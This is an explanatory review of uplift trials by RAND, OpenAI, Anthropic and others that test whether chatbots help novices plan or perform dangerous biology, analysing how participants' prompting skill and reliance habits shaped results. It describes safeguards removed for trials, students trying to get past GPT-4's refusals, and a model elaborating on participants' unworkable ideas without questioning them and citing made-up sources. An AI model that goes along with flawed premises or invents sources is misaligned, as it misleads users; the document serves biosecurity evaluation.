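# How participants' inexperience with chatbots affected early trials of AI help with biology

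## What an uplift trial measures and where the user's skill enters

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large collections of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets anyone use an LLM by typing into a text box. AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could guide someone without training through difficult and dangerous biology. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving chatbots to volunteers and measuring how far the volunteers get.

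Several early trials found little or no measurable uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, found that the LLMs of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM access made no significant difference to how many of 153 beginners completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks. Yet the models do very well when tested on their own. On one test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. One explanation for the gap is that the volunteers used the chatbots badly.

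### Two arms and a task

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define a human uplift study as one that measures the effect of access to an AI system on people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. Uplift is how much better people do when they have an AI model in addition to the resources they already had, usually the internet. The word is a little unfortunate, since some of these studies find no improvement. Its usage also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, the UK AI Safety Institute reserves "uplift" for studies of how bad actors might use AI, while OpenAI has applied it to the gain of one model version over another.

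The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of two groups. The LLM arm can use chatbots and the internet, while the internet arm can use only the internet. Both attempt the same task under the same rules. Random assignment should make the groups roughly alike in biology knowledge, patience and earlier chatbot use, so any difference in their results is probably due to the chatbot. The internet arm is needed because people could find much of what a chatbot tells them by searching online. It is also the easiest part of the design to spoil. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that a drug trial's control group can't buy the drug on the way home, but an internet-arm participant can open a commercial chatbot after hours.

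Scorers work blind. OpenAI's graders did not see which answers came from people with the model, and Hong and colleagues mixed laboratory samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. Participants cannot be blinded because they know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations affect the result. A volunteer who thinks chatbots are useless, for example, may hardly open one. Paskov and colleagues leave it to researchers to decide whether to control for this effect or treat it as part of how people use AI.

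The result can be reported as a difference or a ratio between the arms, and the choice changes how large it sounds. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that LLM access raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success in the LLM arm by the odds in the other arm, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds ratio is always larger than the plain ratio when the LLM arm does better.

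Neither number shows why the gap is the size it is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes roughly this complaint, and argues that uplift studies should replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes the way participants work. Giving up the comparison altogether seems too strong, since a description of people struggling with a chatbot doesn't show how they would have done without it. But the complaint about the numbers is fair, because finding out whether users or models were at fault requires reading the conversations.

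### Plans, questions and laboratory benches

Researchers have run these trials in three settings, and each makes different demands on the user.

Participants in the early trials wrote plans. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students up to five hours to write answers to five research tasks, and experts graded the answers on a ten-point scale. A participant who gets a good reply from the model can submit it almost unchanged, so most of the skill is in getting that reply.

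Other trials had participants answer questions at a computer. Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology problems, some of them coding tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Because such problems have known answers, researchers can also run the model on them directly. In this study, the resulting model-alone score was often higher than the score of beginners using the models.

The third setting is the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and a list of goals with no instructions for reaching them, then assessed the physical products. When participants found a correct answer on the screen, they still had to carry it out by hand.

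### Four ways to lose an answer

Elicitation means getting a model to show the ability it has, through prompts, follow-up questions and tools. Four habits hinder it, each at a different point in the exchange.

A poor prompt limits the model's answer from the start. Someone who types "my experiment failed, why?" will get a list of everything that can go wrong with experiments. If they also described what they did, what they expected and what they saw, the same model could probably narrow the list to two or three possible causes. OpenAI tried to prevent this by training participants to ask for step-by-step reasoning and evidence, and to invite the model to say when it was unsure.

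Participants who ask few follow-up questions miss any information that later replies would have given. First replies tend to be general, and sometimes they contain a mistake that the model would fix if asked about it. One reason OpenAI gave for testing with people is that they can tailor prompts, correct the model and ask follow-up questions, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

Low trust in answers matters later, when the right answer is already on the screen and the user passes over it. This is a form of under-reliance, which means rejecting correct model answers or never seeking them. Use of the model was optional in OpenAI's trial, and a small but noticeable share of the people who had it never sent it a message. Over-reliance is the opposite error, accepting model answers that are wrong. The same person can make both errors, so general advice to trust chatbots more, or to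 trust them less, doesn't help much. Users need to be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

Users also abandon workable approaches when they hit trouble, without telling the model about a problem it might have helped solve. This habit is the hardest to find in the records. The closest data are probably the stopping times from Zhang and colleagues, who let participants stop once they judged that they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. A stopping time shows that someone gave up, but an expert would have to read the transcript to judge whether the approach was worth pursuing.

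### Two kinds of inexperience

Some of the four habits may come from a lack of domain knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with chatbots. Chatbot familiarity is practice in deciding what to ask, how to phrase it, when to press further and when to doubt the answer. Domain knowledge here means knowledge of biology. In these trials, a novice is someone with little or no practical training in biology, whatever their experience with chatbots. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had worked on evaluating language models and writing prompts for them, so they were beginners in biology but not in using chatbots.

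A participant who reads the chatbot's first reply and asks nothing more may be treating it like a search engine, without thinking to challenge the answer. Or they may be fluent with chatbots but know too little biology to notice what the reply is missing. The transcript looks the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues raise both possibilities for their own participants. They suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise an incomplete answer or to know what to ask next, and that effective use may also take more prompting skill than people picked up from a four-hour introduction. They regard the two explanations as compatible and leave it to later trials to separate them.

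About half of the students in OpenAI's trial used LLMs every day, while very few of the experts did. Yet in a small sample of conversations that OpenAI read, the experts asked more detailed questions. The experts also gained more from the model, but their questions may not explain the difference, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the students had the ordinary one.

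People can become familiar with chatbots through ordinary use. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning it. But ordinary use, such as drafting emails, doesn't teach biology. If novices are held back by a lack of domain knowledge, they have to learn some biology or the tool has to compensate, for instance by asking for details that an expert would have given unprompted.

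### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much the user can matter. A novice faces a single problem. Let $b$ be the chance of solving it with the internet alone, $m$ the chance that the model answers a well-put question correctly, $q$ the chance that the user puts the question well, and $t$ the chance that the user acts on the right answer when it comes. The chatbot route works only if the last three all go well, which happens with probability $mqt$. If any of them fails, the user falls back on the internet. So

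$$\text{success} = mqt + (1 - mqt)\,b.$$

If $b = 0.10$ and $m = 0.80$, a perfect user ($q = t = 1$) succeeds with probability 0.82, while a moderately skilled user ($q = 0.6$, $t = 0.7$) succeeds with probability 0.40. The measured uplift falls from 72 percentage points to 30, even though the model is the same.

For the weaker user, a better model that raises $m$ to 0.95 lifts success only to 0.46, and a model that was never wrong would bring it to 0.48. Keeping the old model but raising both $q$ and $t$ to 0.9 gives 0.68.

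Poor prompting and too few follow-up questions both lower $q$. Someone who phrases the question well four times in ten, but always tries a second time, reaches $q = 0.64$ if the two tries are independent. They won't quite be, because whatever spoiled the first try is probably still there for the second. Distrust and giving up halfway both lower $t$.

A trial measures only the two success rates, 0.10 and 0.40. These determine the product $mqt$, about a third, but not its separate factors, so a mediocre model with perfect users could produce the same result as a good model with clumsy ones. The model-alone score is useful because it gives a rough value for $m$. The value is rough because experts write the test questions, which may be better phrased than a novice's own.

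The formula's most important omission is the harm from accepting wrong answers. It treats a user whom the chatbot fails as going back to the internet with the same chance of success as before, but a user who believes a wrong answer stops looking. If that happens with probability $w$, the chance of success becomes $mqt + (1 - mqt - w)\,b$. Over-reliance therefore does the most harm where people could have managed on their own. With $w = 0.3$, the weaker user drops only from 0.40 to 0.37, because they were unlikely to succeed using the internet anyway. On an easier problem with $b = 0.5$, the same error rate takes them from 0.67 to 0.52, which removes nearly all of the uplift.

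Misplaced belief of this kind does occur. In Zhang and colleagues' study, LLM-arm participants who said they were 100% confident scored about 0.45 on average. Equally confident participants in the internet arm scored about 0.35, so overconfidence was not unique to chatbot users. In a laboratory, a wrong answer also uses up days and materials, which a formula for one attempt at one problem leaves out. Hong and colleagues report that models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and that LLM-arm participants submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm, but those requests were no more likely to be correct.

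Time spent with a chatbot also leaves less time for searching. OpenAI's participants opened fewer web pages when they had the model, so the fallback in the LLM arm may be worse than $b$.

The success rates of 0.10 and 0.40 also leave out manual skill. If only one novice in five, in either arm, can carry out a correct plan by hand, the rates fall to 0.02 and 0.08. The ratio is still four, but in arms of 75 people the difference is one or two successes against six, which a trial could easily fail to distinguish from chance. A weak laboratory result can therefore occur even if participants used the chatbot well.

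One of the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' interviews complained that uplift studies conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, once they had become much better at it. A trial measures $q$ and $t$ for the people it recruited, with the interface they had, during the weeks it ran. Are those values roughly fixed, or do they rise with practice and better tools?

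## Written planning trials: RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic

The earliest evidence on that question comes from trials in which people wrote plans. The research institute RAND and the AI developer OpenAI each published one in January 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published several in 2025 and 2026. Chatbots changed a great deal over that period. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI's participants used GPT-4, while Anthropic's used a series of Claude models up to April 2026.

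### RAND's fifteen teams

In the RAND trial, Mouton and colleagues divided 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, into 15 teams of three. Each team played a malicious group in one of four invented scenarios and had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. The main experiment used 12 of the teams, three per scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, which RAND calls LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND did not disclose which models these were.

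Some members of RAND's main teams already had experience with chatbots. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of LLMs. Every team also received a two-page introduction to the assistant, which covered holding a conversation, how the assistant keeps track of context within a thread, standing instructions and phrasing prompts. That was little preparation for a project of up to 240 hours per team, but the length of the project gave participants far more time to learn by trying than those in the later written trials had.

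Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work and the security experts judged the operation. RAND combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which lowers the score of a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other. Scores of 5 and 1 combine to 2.2, while two scores of 3 combine to 3.0. The experts scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and then scored again.

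Teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 times in 100. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached 7, where the part of the scale that RAND labels satisfactory begins.

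The comparison was small, with four teams against eight. Mouton and colleagues estimate that it could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. The results also varied widely between scenarios. LLM A's team scored 0.79 and 1.23 points higher than the internet-only team in two scenarios and 0.34 and 1.20 points lower in the other two. Mouton and colleagues think the teams' differing skills, backgrounds and approaches probably caused much more of the variation than chatbot access did.

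RAND also talked to the teams about their experience and read the chat logs. Users of LLM A were mostly disappointed. One team said that it "just saves time" and offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. Another found it hard to use even as a research assistant and went back to Google. The logs show that LLM A refused many of the teams' detailed questions, which explains much of the disappointment. Teams that turned to Google were therefore not simply under-relying on the chatbot.

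LLM B answered more readily and its users liked it better, but their plans were worse on average. One team sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. Another found that the longer they used the model, the more fact-checking they had to do, and members of a third thought the checking might cancel out whatever they gained. The team in the first scenario was happy with the model and said it had supplied the information they needed, but their plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve. Mouton and colleagues suggest that LLM B's users may have relied on it too much, accepting wrong information without checking it, and that users may also have lost time by checking so much. RAND's data don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true of different teams.

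The teams also differed in how closely they worked with the model. RAND describes this using two terms from earlier research on knowledge workers. A "centaur" divides the tasks between person and model, and a "cyborg" keeps the model involved throughout. Some teams tried the cyborg approach, but most went back to dividing up the tasks. RAND thinks this was probably because the assignment was complex, though the change would also fit people falling back on methods they already knew.

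There is little evidence in this record that clumsy prompting was the main cause of RAND's result. The models refused, made mistakes, or gave answers that a search would also have found, and Mouton and colleagues found nothing in the logs that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. But the logs contain only answers to questions that participants asked, so they can't show what a more skilled user would have got from the same model.

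### The team that knew chatbots well

RAND partly tested whether inexperience with chatbots held its teams back. Its researchers had noticed that the main teams were struggling to get useful help, so they added a team of people who were highly experienced with LLMs but had no background in biology or in planning operations. RAND also added two teams of people who had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. All three extra teams worked on the same scenario, where their scores can be compared with those of the main teams.

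| Team in this scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Little LLM or biology experience | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Highly experienced with LLMs | – | – | 5.24 |

The LLM-experienced team scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 teams and just ahead of a main team in another scenario, which scored 5.11. The two inexperienced teams came last and third from last. Among the teams that used LLM B, scores rose with LLM experience, from 1.25 to 3.24 to 5.24, which is the pattern one would expect if chatbot skill decided the results.

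The top score is less reliable than it looks, however. The team started and finished later than the others. Four experts scored its plan instead of eight, without the formal group discussion after which the other plans lost more than half a point on average. Subtracting 0.50 would leave the team with 4.74, second overall but still well ahead of everyone else in its scenario. The difference in scoring could therefore explain its first place, but probably not its whole lead within the scenario. The score also comes from only one team, and in a different scenario, two main teams that RAND had composed in the same way finished 1.87 points apart.

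The one team that RAND chose for its experience with chatbots did best by reading published research. RAND's researchers read its logs, talked to its members and concluded that their skill with chatbots had not influenced their performance. The biology in the team's plan came mainly from diligent reading during the exercise, and the operational side didn't depend on the model either. Walsh (2024), reviewing the RAND and OpenAI trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the team as adept at interpreting the literature about language models, which would be a chatbot skill of a sort, but the literature described in the RAND report is biology papers.

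The team's success also counts against the other explanation, a lack of domain knowledge. Its members had no background in biology, yet they tied for the second-highest biology score among the 15 teams. A few weeks of careful reading apparently made up for much of what they lacked, at least for a written plan. People who become expert with LLMs may also tend to be persistent, quick to learn an unfamiliar subject and comfortable with technical papers. If so, researchers who compare experienced chatbot users with inexperienced ones will attribute gains from general research ability to the chatbot.

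The low scores of the inexperienced teams are hard to interpret because RAND ran no internet-only team with the same background. The chatbot may have helped them a little, done nothing or made things worse. These teams also lacked two kinds of experience at once, so the effect of each is hard to separate. The inexperienced team with LLM A finished only 0.25 points behind the main team with LLM A, and scored slightly higher on biology, 1.50 against 1.25. The large gap appeared with LLM B, the more forthcoming of the two models. Perhaps a forthcoming but unreliable chatbot misleads inexperienced people more easily, but two teams are too few to establish that.

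In Walsh's summary, who is on the team probably matters more than whether the team has an LLM. This fairly describes RAND's scores, but it leaves open which of the team members' qualities mattered. RAND interpreted the logs as suggesting that skill with the literature mattered more than skill with the chatbot.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI prepared its participants more thoroughly for a much shorter task. Before the 50 biologists and 50 students began, Gryphon Scientific ran a training session using material OpenAI had written on language models. The session covered prompting and typical failures such as invented facts, and participants had time to try the model and ask staff questions. Half of each group then had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The model had no browsing or data-analysis tools.

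Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on the ten-point scale than experts without it. Students gained 0.25 points. For completeness, which measured whether answers included the necessary details, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. GPT-4 didn't make participants faster or their answers more original.

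None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of comparisons grows. Researchers use it because a study that compares two groups on many outcomes will probably find a striking difference on one of them by chance. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction. If they are right, OpenAI's trial did find some uplift, which leaves less of a failure to attribute to participants' inexperience. In any case, OpenAI acknowledges that the trial could detect only very large effects.

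The scoring affected the result too. Walsh notes that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. One omission that a follow-up question might have fixed could lower a score more than several poor prompts later on. By contrast, the completeness scores may have exaggerated the benefit of chatbots. OpenAI suspects that part of the gain in completeness reflects what people recorded rather than what they learned, because chatbots write long, detailed answers, while people who search the web don't always write down everything they find.

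All but two of the 100 participants finished within the five hours, and the median finishing time was about three hours in both groups. Yet on four of the five tasks very few people scored 9 or 10. Most people, then, stopped with hours to spare and an answer that could have been better, presumably because they thought they were done. This fits the idea that people can't see what a reply is missing, but it isn't unique to chatbot users, since OpenAI found no difference in time between people with and without the model.

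Participants who ignored GPT-4 probably lowered the average gain only slightly. OpenAI reports that a "small but significant" fraction of participants either ignored the model or relied on it exclusively, so those who ignored it were fewer still. If one person in ten never used it and gained nothing, an average gain of 0.88 across the whole arm would mean a gain of 0.98 among those who did use it. Even if half the students had ignored GPT-4, their average gain of 0.25 would mean a gain of only 0.50 among those who used it. Non-use can hide a large effect only if it is very common, and most participants did use the model. OpenAI kept use optional partly because real attackers might also wrongly dismiss chatbots.

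### Earlier chatbot use and the experts' larger gain

OpenAI worried that people who already used LLMs would get more from GPT-4, so it asked participants how often they used LLMs. It found no effect of earlier use on average accuracy. This is the most direct evidence in these early trials against the view that unfamiliarity with chatbots held people back.

It is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI says that the small groups limited what it could conclude. Only 25 students had the model, and about half of all the students used LLMs every day, so comparing daily users with the other students in that arm would set roughly 12 people against 13. By the usual calculation, groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation, which is large. Very few of the experts used LLMs daily, so the same comparison was barely possible for them. Pooling the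 two cohorts wouldn't help much, because the frequent users were mostly students, who knew less biology, and that could hide any advantage from practice with chatbots.

How often someone uses a chatbot is also only a rough measure of how well they use it. A student who asks for a lecture summary every evening has used an LLM hundreds of times without ever pressing it on a technical point. OpenAI's training gave every participant the same advice, which should have narrowed any initial gap.

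Another problem is that OpenAI measured the link between earlier chatbot use and average accuracy, which does not show whether earlier use changed how much GPT-4 helped. A characteristic that changes the size of a treatment's effect is called a moderator. To show that earlier chatbot use is a moderator, a trial has to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet, and find a larger gain among frequent users than among other participants. Frequent users might score higher with or without GPT-4 because they are more comfortable doing research on a computer, or they might gain more from it but score the same overall. Detecting a moderator takes many more participants than detecting the effect itself, and OpenAI's trial was too small even for the effect.

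The experts had used chatbots less than the students but gained more than three times as much in accuracy. This doesn't establish that knowledge of biology matters more than familiarity with chatbots, because the experts, unlike the students, used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse questions. OpenAI gave them that version partly to make up for their inexperience with LLMs.

OpenAI found that the research version differed from the standard one in more than refusals. It wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures and would cite sources, some of which it made up. Students with the standard version spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past its refusals. Estimates of how often refusals occurred depend on the method. A keyword search found them in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to classify the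 replies, it counted 28 with problems among the students and 17 among the experts. Both methods also picked up some technical errors.

The experts differed from the students in their knowledge of biology, their habits with chatbots and the model they used. They also worked at a secure site with a supervisor watching their screens. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered their gain. The experts' unfamiliarity with chatbots may have reduced their gain while the better model more than made up for it, and no one could tell from the averages.

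### Anthropic's trials in 2025

After these two studies, developers published few written trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a table comparing seven AI companies, listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six. Later results therefore come mainly from Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of new models but give few details about the participants.

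In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The participants were contractors from Sepal AI and Mercor, two firms that supply people for AI development work. They could use any software, including Claude's research tools, but Anthropic gave them no specific guidance or hints about how to use it. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

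The internet-only group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expresses this uplift as a ratio, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric. Every participant still made at least one error that would have caused the plan to fail.

These people had less instruction than OpenAI's participants and much less time than RAND's, yet they gained far more. That makes it hard to argue that people need training before a chatbot can help them with a written plan. Prior experience could still have mattered, because Anthropic does not report how much the participants had used chatbots before, and contractors from firms that work with AI developers may well have used them a great deal.

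The contractors who used the two Claude models came from the same sources and had the same lack of guidance, but Sonnet 4 raised scores by 17 points and Opus 4 by 38. The groups were small, the scores were uncertain by 11 to 13 points either way, and Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the finished one. Even so, a difference that large is difficult to attribute to how people prompted.

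Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an important update to RAND's, on the grounds that models had become substantially better between 2023 and mid-2025. Models had improved, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's chatbots refused many questions and Anthropic's did not. RAND's teams had weeks, enough time for a determined reader to catch up without a chatbot. Anthropic's participants had two days, which made a tool that finds and assembles information quickly more useful. The rubrics also differed. The gap between the two results therefore can't be attributed entirely to better models, though I see no sign that better-trained users caused it either.

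### Biologists with Claude, and Claude without them

Anthropic also ran a series of trials with people who knew more biology, all with doctorates or comparable expertise. They had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Deloitte's rubric included 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.32 times for Sonnet 3.7.

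Those ratios come from trials of different lengths, four days for Opus 4.5 and two for Opus 4. Dividing each score by its ratio gives the internet-only groups about 0.34 in the longer trial and 0.27 in the shorter one, so people without Claude also did better with more time. For this reason, Anthropic compares each LLM arm with its own internet arm. A trial's results depend partly on how long people have to work with the chatbot, and a longer trial also gives inexperienced users more time to improve.

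Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which people worked on a task with the model. Anthropic also ran the model on the same task five times without a participant and with wider access to tools, to see whether this would close gaps in elicitation or tool use that it had observed in trials with people. RAND's and OpenAI's trials did not include such runs.

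| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Time allowed | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview with no participant | 5 | – | 4.0 |

The model's runs without the biologists were barely better than the biologists' work with it, which suggests that the biologists weren't leaving much of its ability unused. Each of the five runs made between three and five critical errors, while the best protocol from a person with Mythos Preview had only two, so at least one participant added something to what the model could do alone.

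This is the closest any of the planning trials comes to measuring how much of a model's ability participants failed to draw out, and it suggests that they missed little. However, the model-alone score comes from only five runs and depends on the setup that Anthropic built for them. A better setup might have shown more ability that the biologists had failed to draw out. The result also applies only to people with doctoral training in biology, who could judge the model's answers themselves.

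In the table, people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5 (Anthropic first reported the Opus 4.5 figure as 5.8). The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, but groups of ten can differ by that much by chance. Small groups would also make it hard to track users' growing skill by comparing one of these trials with the next.

Two other exercises in the Mythos Preview card give more detail on how users and the model interact. More than a dozen specialists questioned the model at length, and several independently concluded that it helps most in the areas users know least about. One cautioned that this impression might partly come from the difficulty of spotting errors outside one's own field. The specialists also found that the model stated speculative predictions as confidently as well-established steps. Users can't tell from the tone which answers need checking,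 so practice with chatbots offers limited protection unless it has taught them to check however confident the model sounds.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with doctorates to spend up to 16 hours with the model developing a plan for a catastrophic biological event. Outside experts graded the plans and judged that none was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise. Someone more used to chatbots might have asked for objections before asking for details, but Anthropic does not report whether any of the ten did.

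## Computer-based tests that compare novices with the model working alone

Anthropic's runs without participants suggested that biologists with doctorates left little of the model's ability unused. Beginners left more of a model's ability unused in a study from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit (Zhang and colleagues, February 2026). Access to models from the middle of 2025 helped the beginners a great deal, but on some tests they would have scored higher by submitting the best model's answers unchanged.

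### Who answered what

Zhang and colleagues report on 57 participants. The 47 with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did the coding tasks for $50 an hour. The 10 without one answered the written questions for $28 an hour. Most of these 10 had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, though two had studied computing.

Two of the eight problem sets involved coding, and the other six contained 206 written questions in total. Participants had up to an hour and a half per question in four of the written sets, and up to four or six hours in the other two. Three sets used questions with several correct options, and participants had to pick exactly the right combination to get credit. This strict scoring helps explain why people with only the internet scored about 5% on one of these sets.

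Participants in the LLM arm could use several chatbots and compare their replies. They sent a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 37.5% of tasks they also used Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says such a setup can be expected to raise scores because people can ask one model to check another's work. The model-alone scores came from single models, so participants had an advantage in this respect.

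A few participants knew more biology than "novice" implies. One in the internet arm wrote about relying on past laboratory experience, and one in the LLM arm recalled how a standard technique worked before asking the model for details.

### Scores with and without a person

In this study, novices with LLM assistance were about 3.4 times as accurate overall as those without it, but commentators have mostly described the gain as fourfold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, states that LLM-assisted novices were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the study and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, also describes a fourfold gain in accuracy.

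The gain is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, lies well above 1, the value for no effect. Researchers need the model's score when working alone to find out how much larger the gain could have been. They give the model the questions directly, so nobody has to write prompts, choose between replies or decide what to believe. If a model scores 60% alone and people using it score 40%, those people either never obtained some of the correct answers it could give or rejected them. The internet arm can't show this loss, because it only measures how people do without the chatbot.

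In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that uplift studies include a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. They also want to identify cases where a person merely passed on the model's output. To measure whether people and models achieve more together, they divide the score of people using the model by the higher of the scores that people and the model get separately. A result above 1 means that the combination beat both.

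The table gives scores on five of the written sets as fractions of the maximum. The experts had the internet but no LLM. A dash means the paper's discussion of its results gives no number.

| Set of questions | Internet arm | LLM arm | Model alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 0.310 |
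| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | – | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | – | 0.278 | 0.211 (best), 0.107 (average) | – |

These scores are higher than the LLM arm's overall figure of about 17%. That figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for variability, so it isn't a simple average of the scores for each set.

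On the molecular biology test, the model alone scored almost twice as high as people who had models to help them. On LAB-Bench, it scored 18 percentage points higher. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is about 0.51 for the molecular biology test and, assuming that the internet arm scored below the model, 0.70 for LAB-Bench. Beginners with LLMs scored higher than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, and lower on the molecular biology test.

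*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites the virology test's original results, in which the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. Compared with these separate results, beginners with LLMs scored higher than the virologists but well below the model.

The formula from the invented example in the first section uses such scores to estimate roughly how much of the model's ability users captured. On the virology test, success rose from 0.051 to 0.277, which implies that the chatbot route worked about 24% of the time. Dividing by the leading model's score of 0.438 gives 0.54, so participants captured about half of that model's ability. The same calculation gives 0.84 on the pathogen test, but the comparison there is with the average model. The choice of comparison model may explain much of the difference between 0.54 and 0.84.

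People with LLMs did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic fields. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that going back and forth with a model is most valuable on open-ended questions. But the comparison used only 18 questions, each answered by one participant. The participants' score of 0.278 is equivalent to five right answers and the best model's 0.211 to just under four, so one more wrong answer from the participants would have removed nearly all of their lead.

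Results on the coding sets varied more. On one task the LLM arm averaged 0.778 and the internet arm 0.167, the largest difference in the study, while on another everyone in both arms scored zero. The longest task, a virology problem, was the only one of the eight sets on which the internet arm did better (0.582 against 0.534), and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both arms had received the scientific paper that the task depended on. Zhang and colleagues think this left the chatbot less to contribute, because participants had to read the relevant literature but not search for it.

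The model-alone score for that task is hard to use as a baseline. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average, and an error in the participants' version of the question left out part of the instructions. A participant who scored above the model average therefore didn't necessarily add anything.

### Checking and deferring

Users can lose a model's answers at several points, and any of these could have caused the gap between people and models. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in what participants wrote after each task about where they had been stuck, what they had used the LLM for and when it had misled them. An LLM then tagged this writing with labels from a list of 21, such as "verification of LLM output".

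By this method, 83.1% of participants in the LLM arm tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. 80.5% asked a chatbot directly for an answer, for example by pasting in the question. Participants generally deferred heavily to the models' suggestions, and those who deferred more tended to score better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying too little on the models may partly explain why people did worse than the models alone.

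The verification figure counts participants who mentioned checking at least once, so it could include someone who checked one answer and accepted the next twenty. It leaves out anyone who checked every answer without mentioning it, and it could include people who wrote that they had double-checked but had only asked the same chatbot whether it was sure. One participant on the molecular biology test did ask the LLM to double-check their answers, which is a weak form of checking because a model can repeat its own mistake.

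The percentages cover only 57 people, but they fit counts out of 77 in the LLM arm and 68 in the internet arm. Some people must therefore be counted more than once, perhaps once for each set of problems they worked on, so the habits of a few very active participants may strongly affect the percentages.

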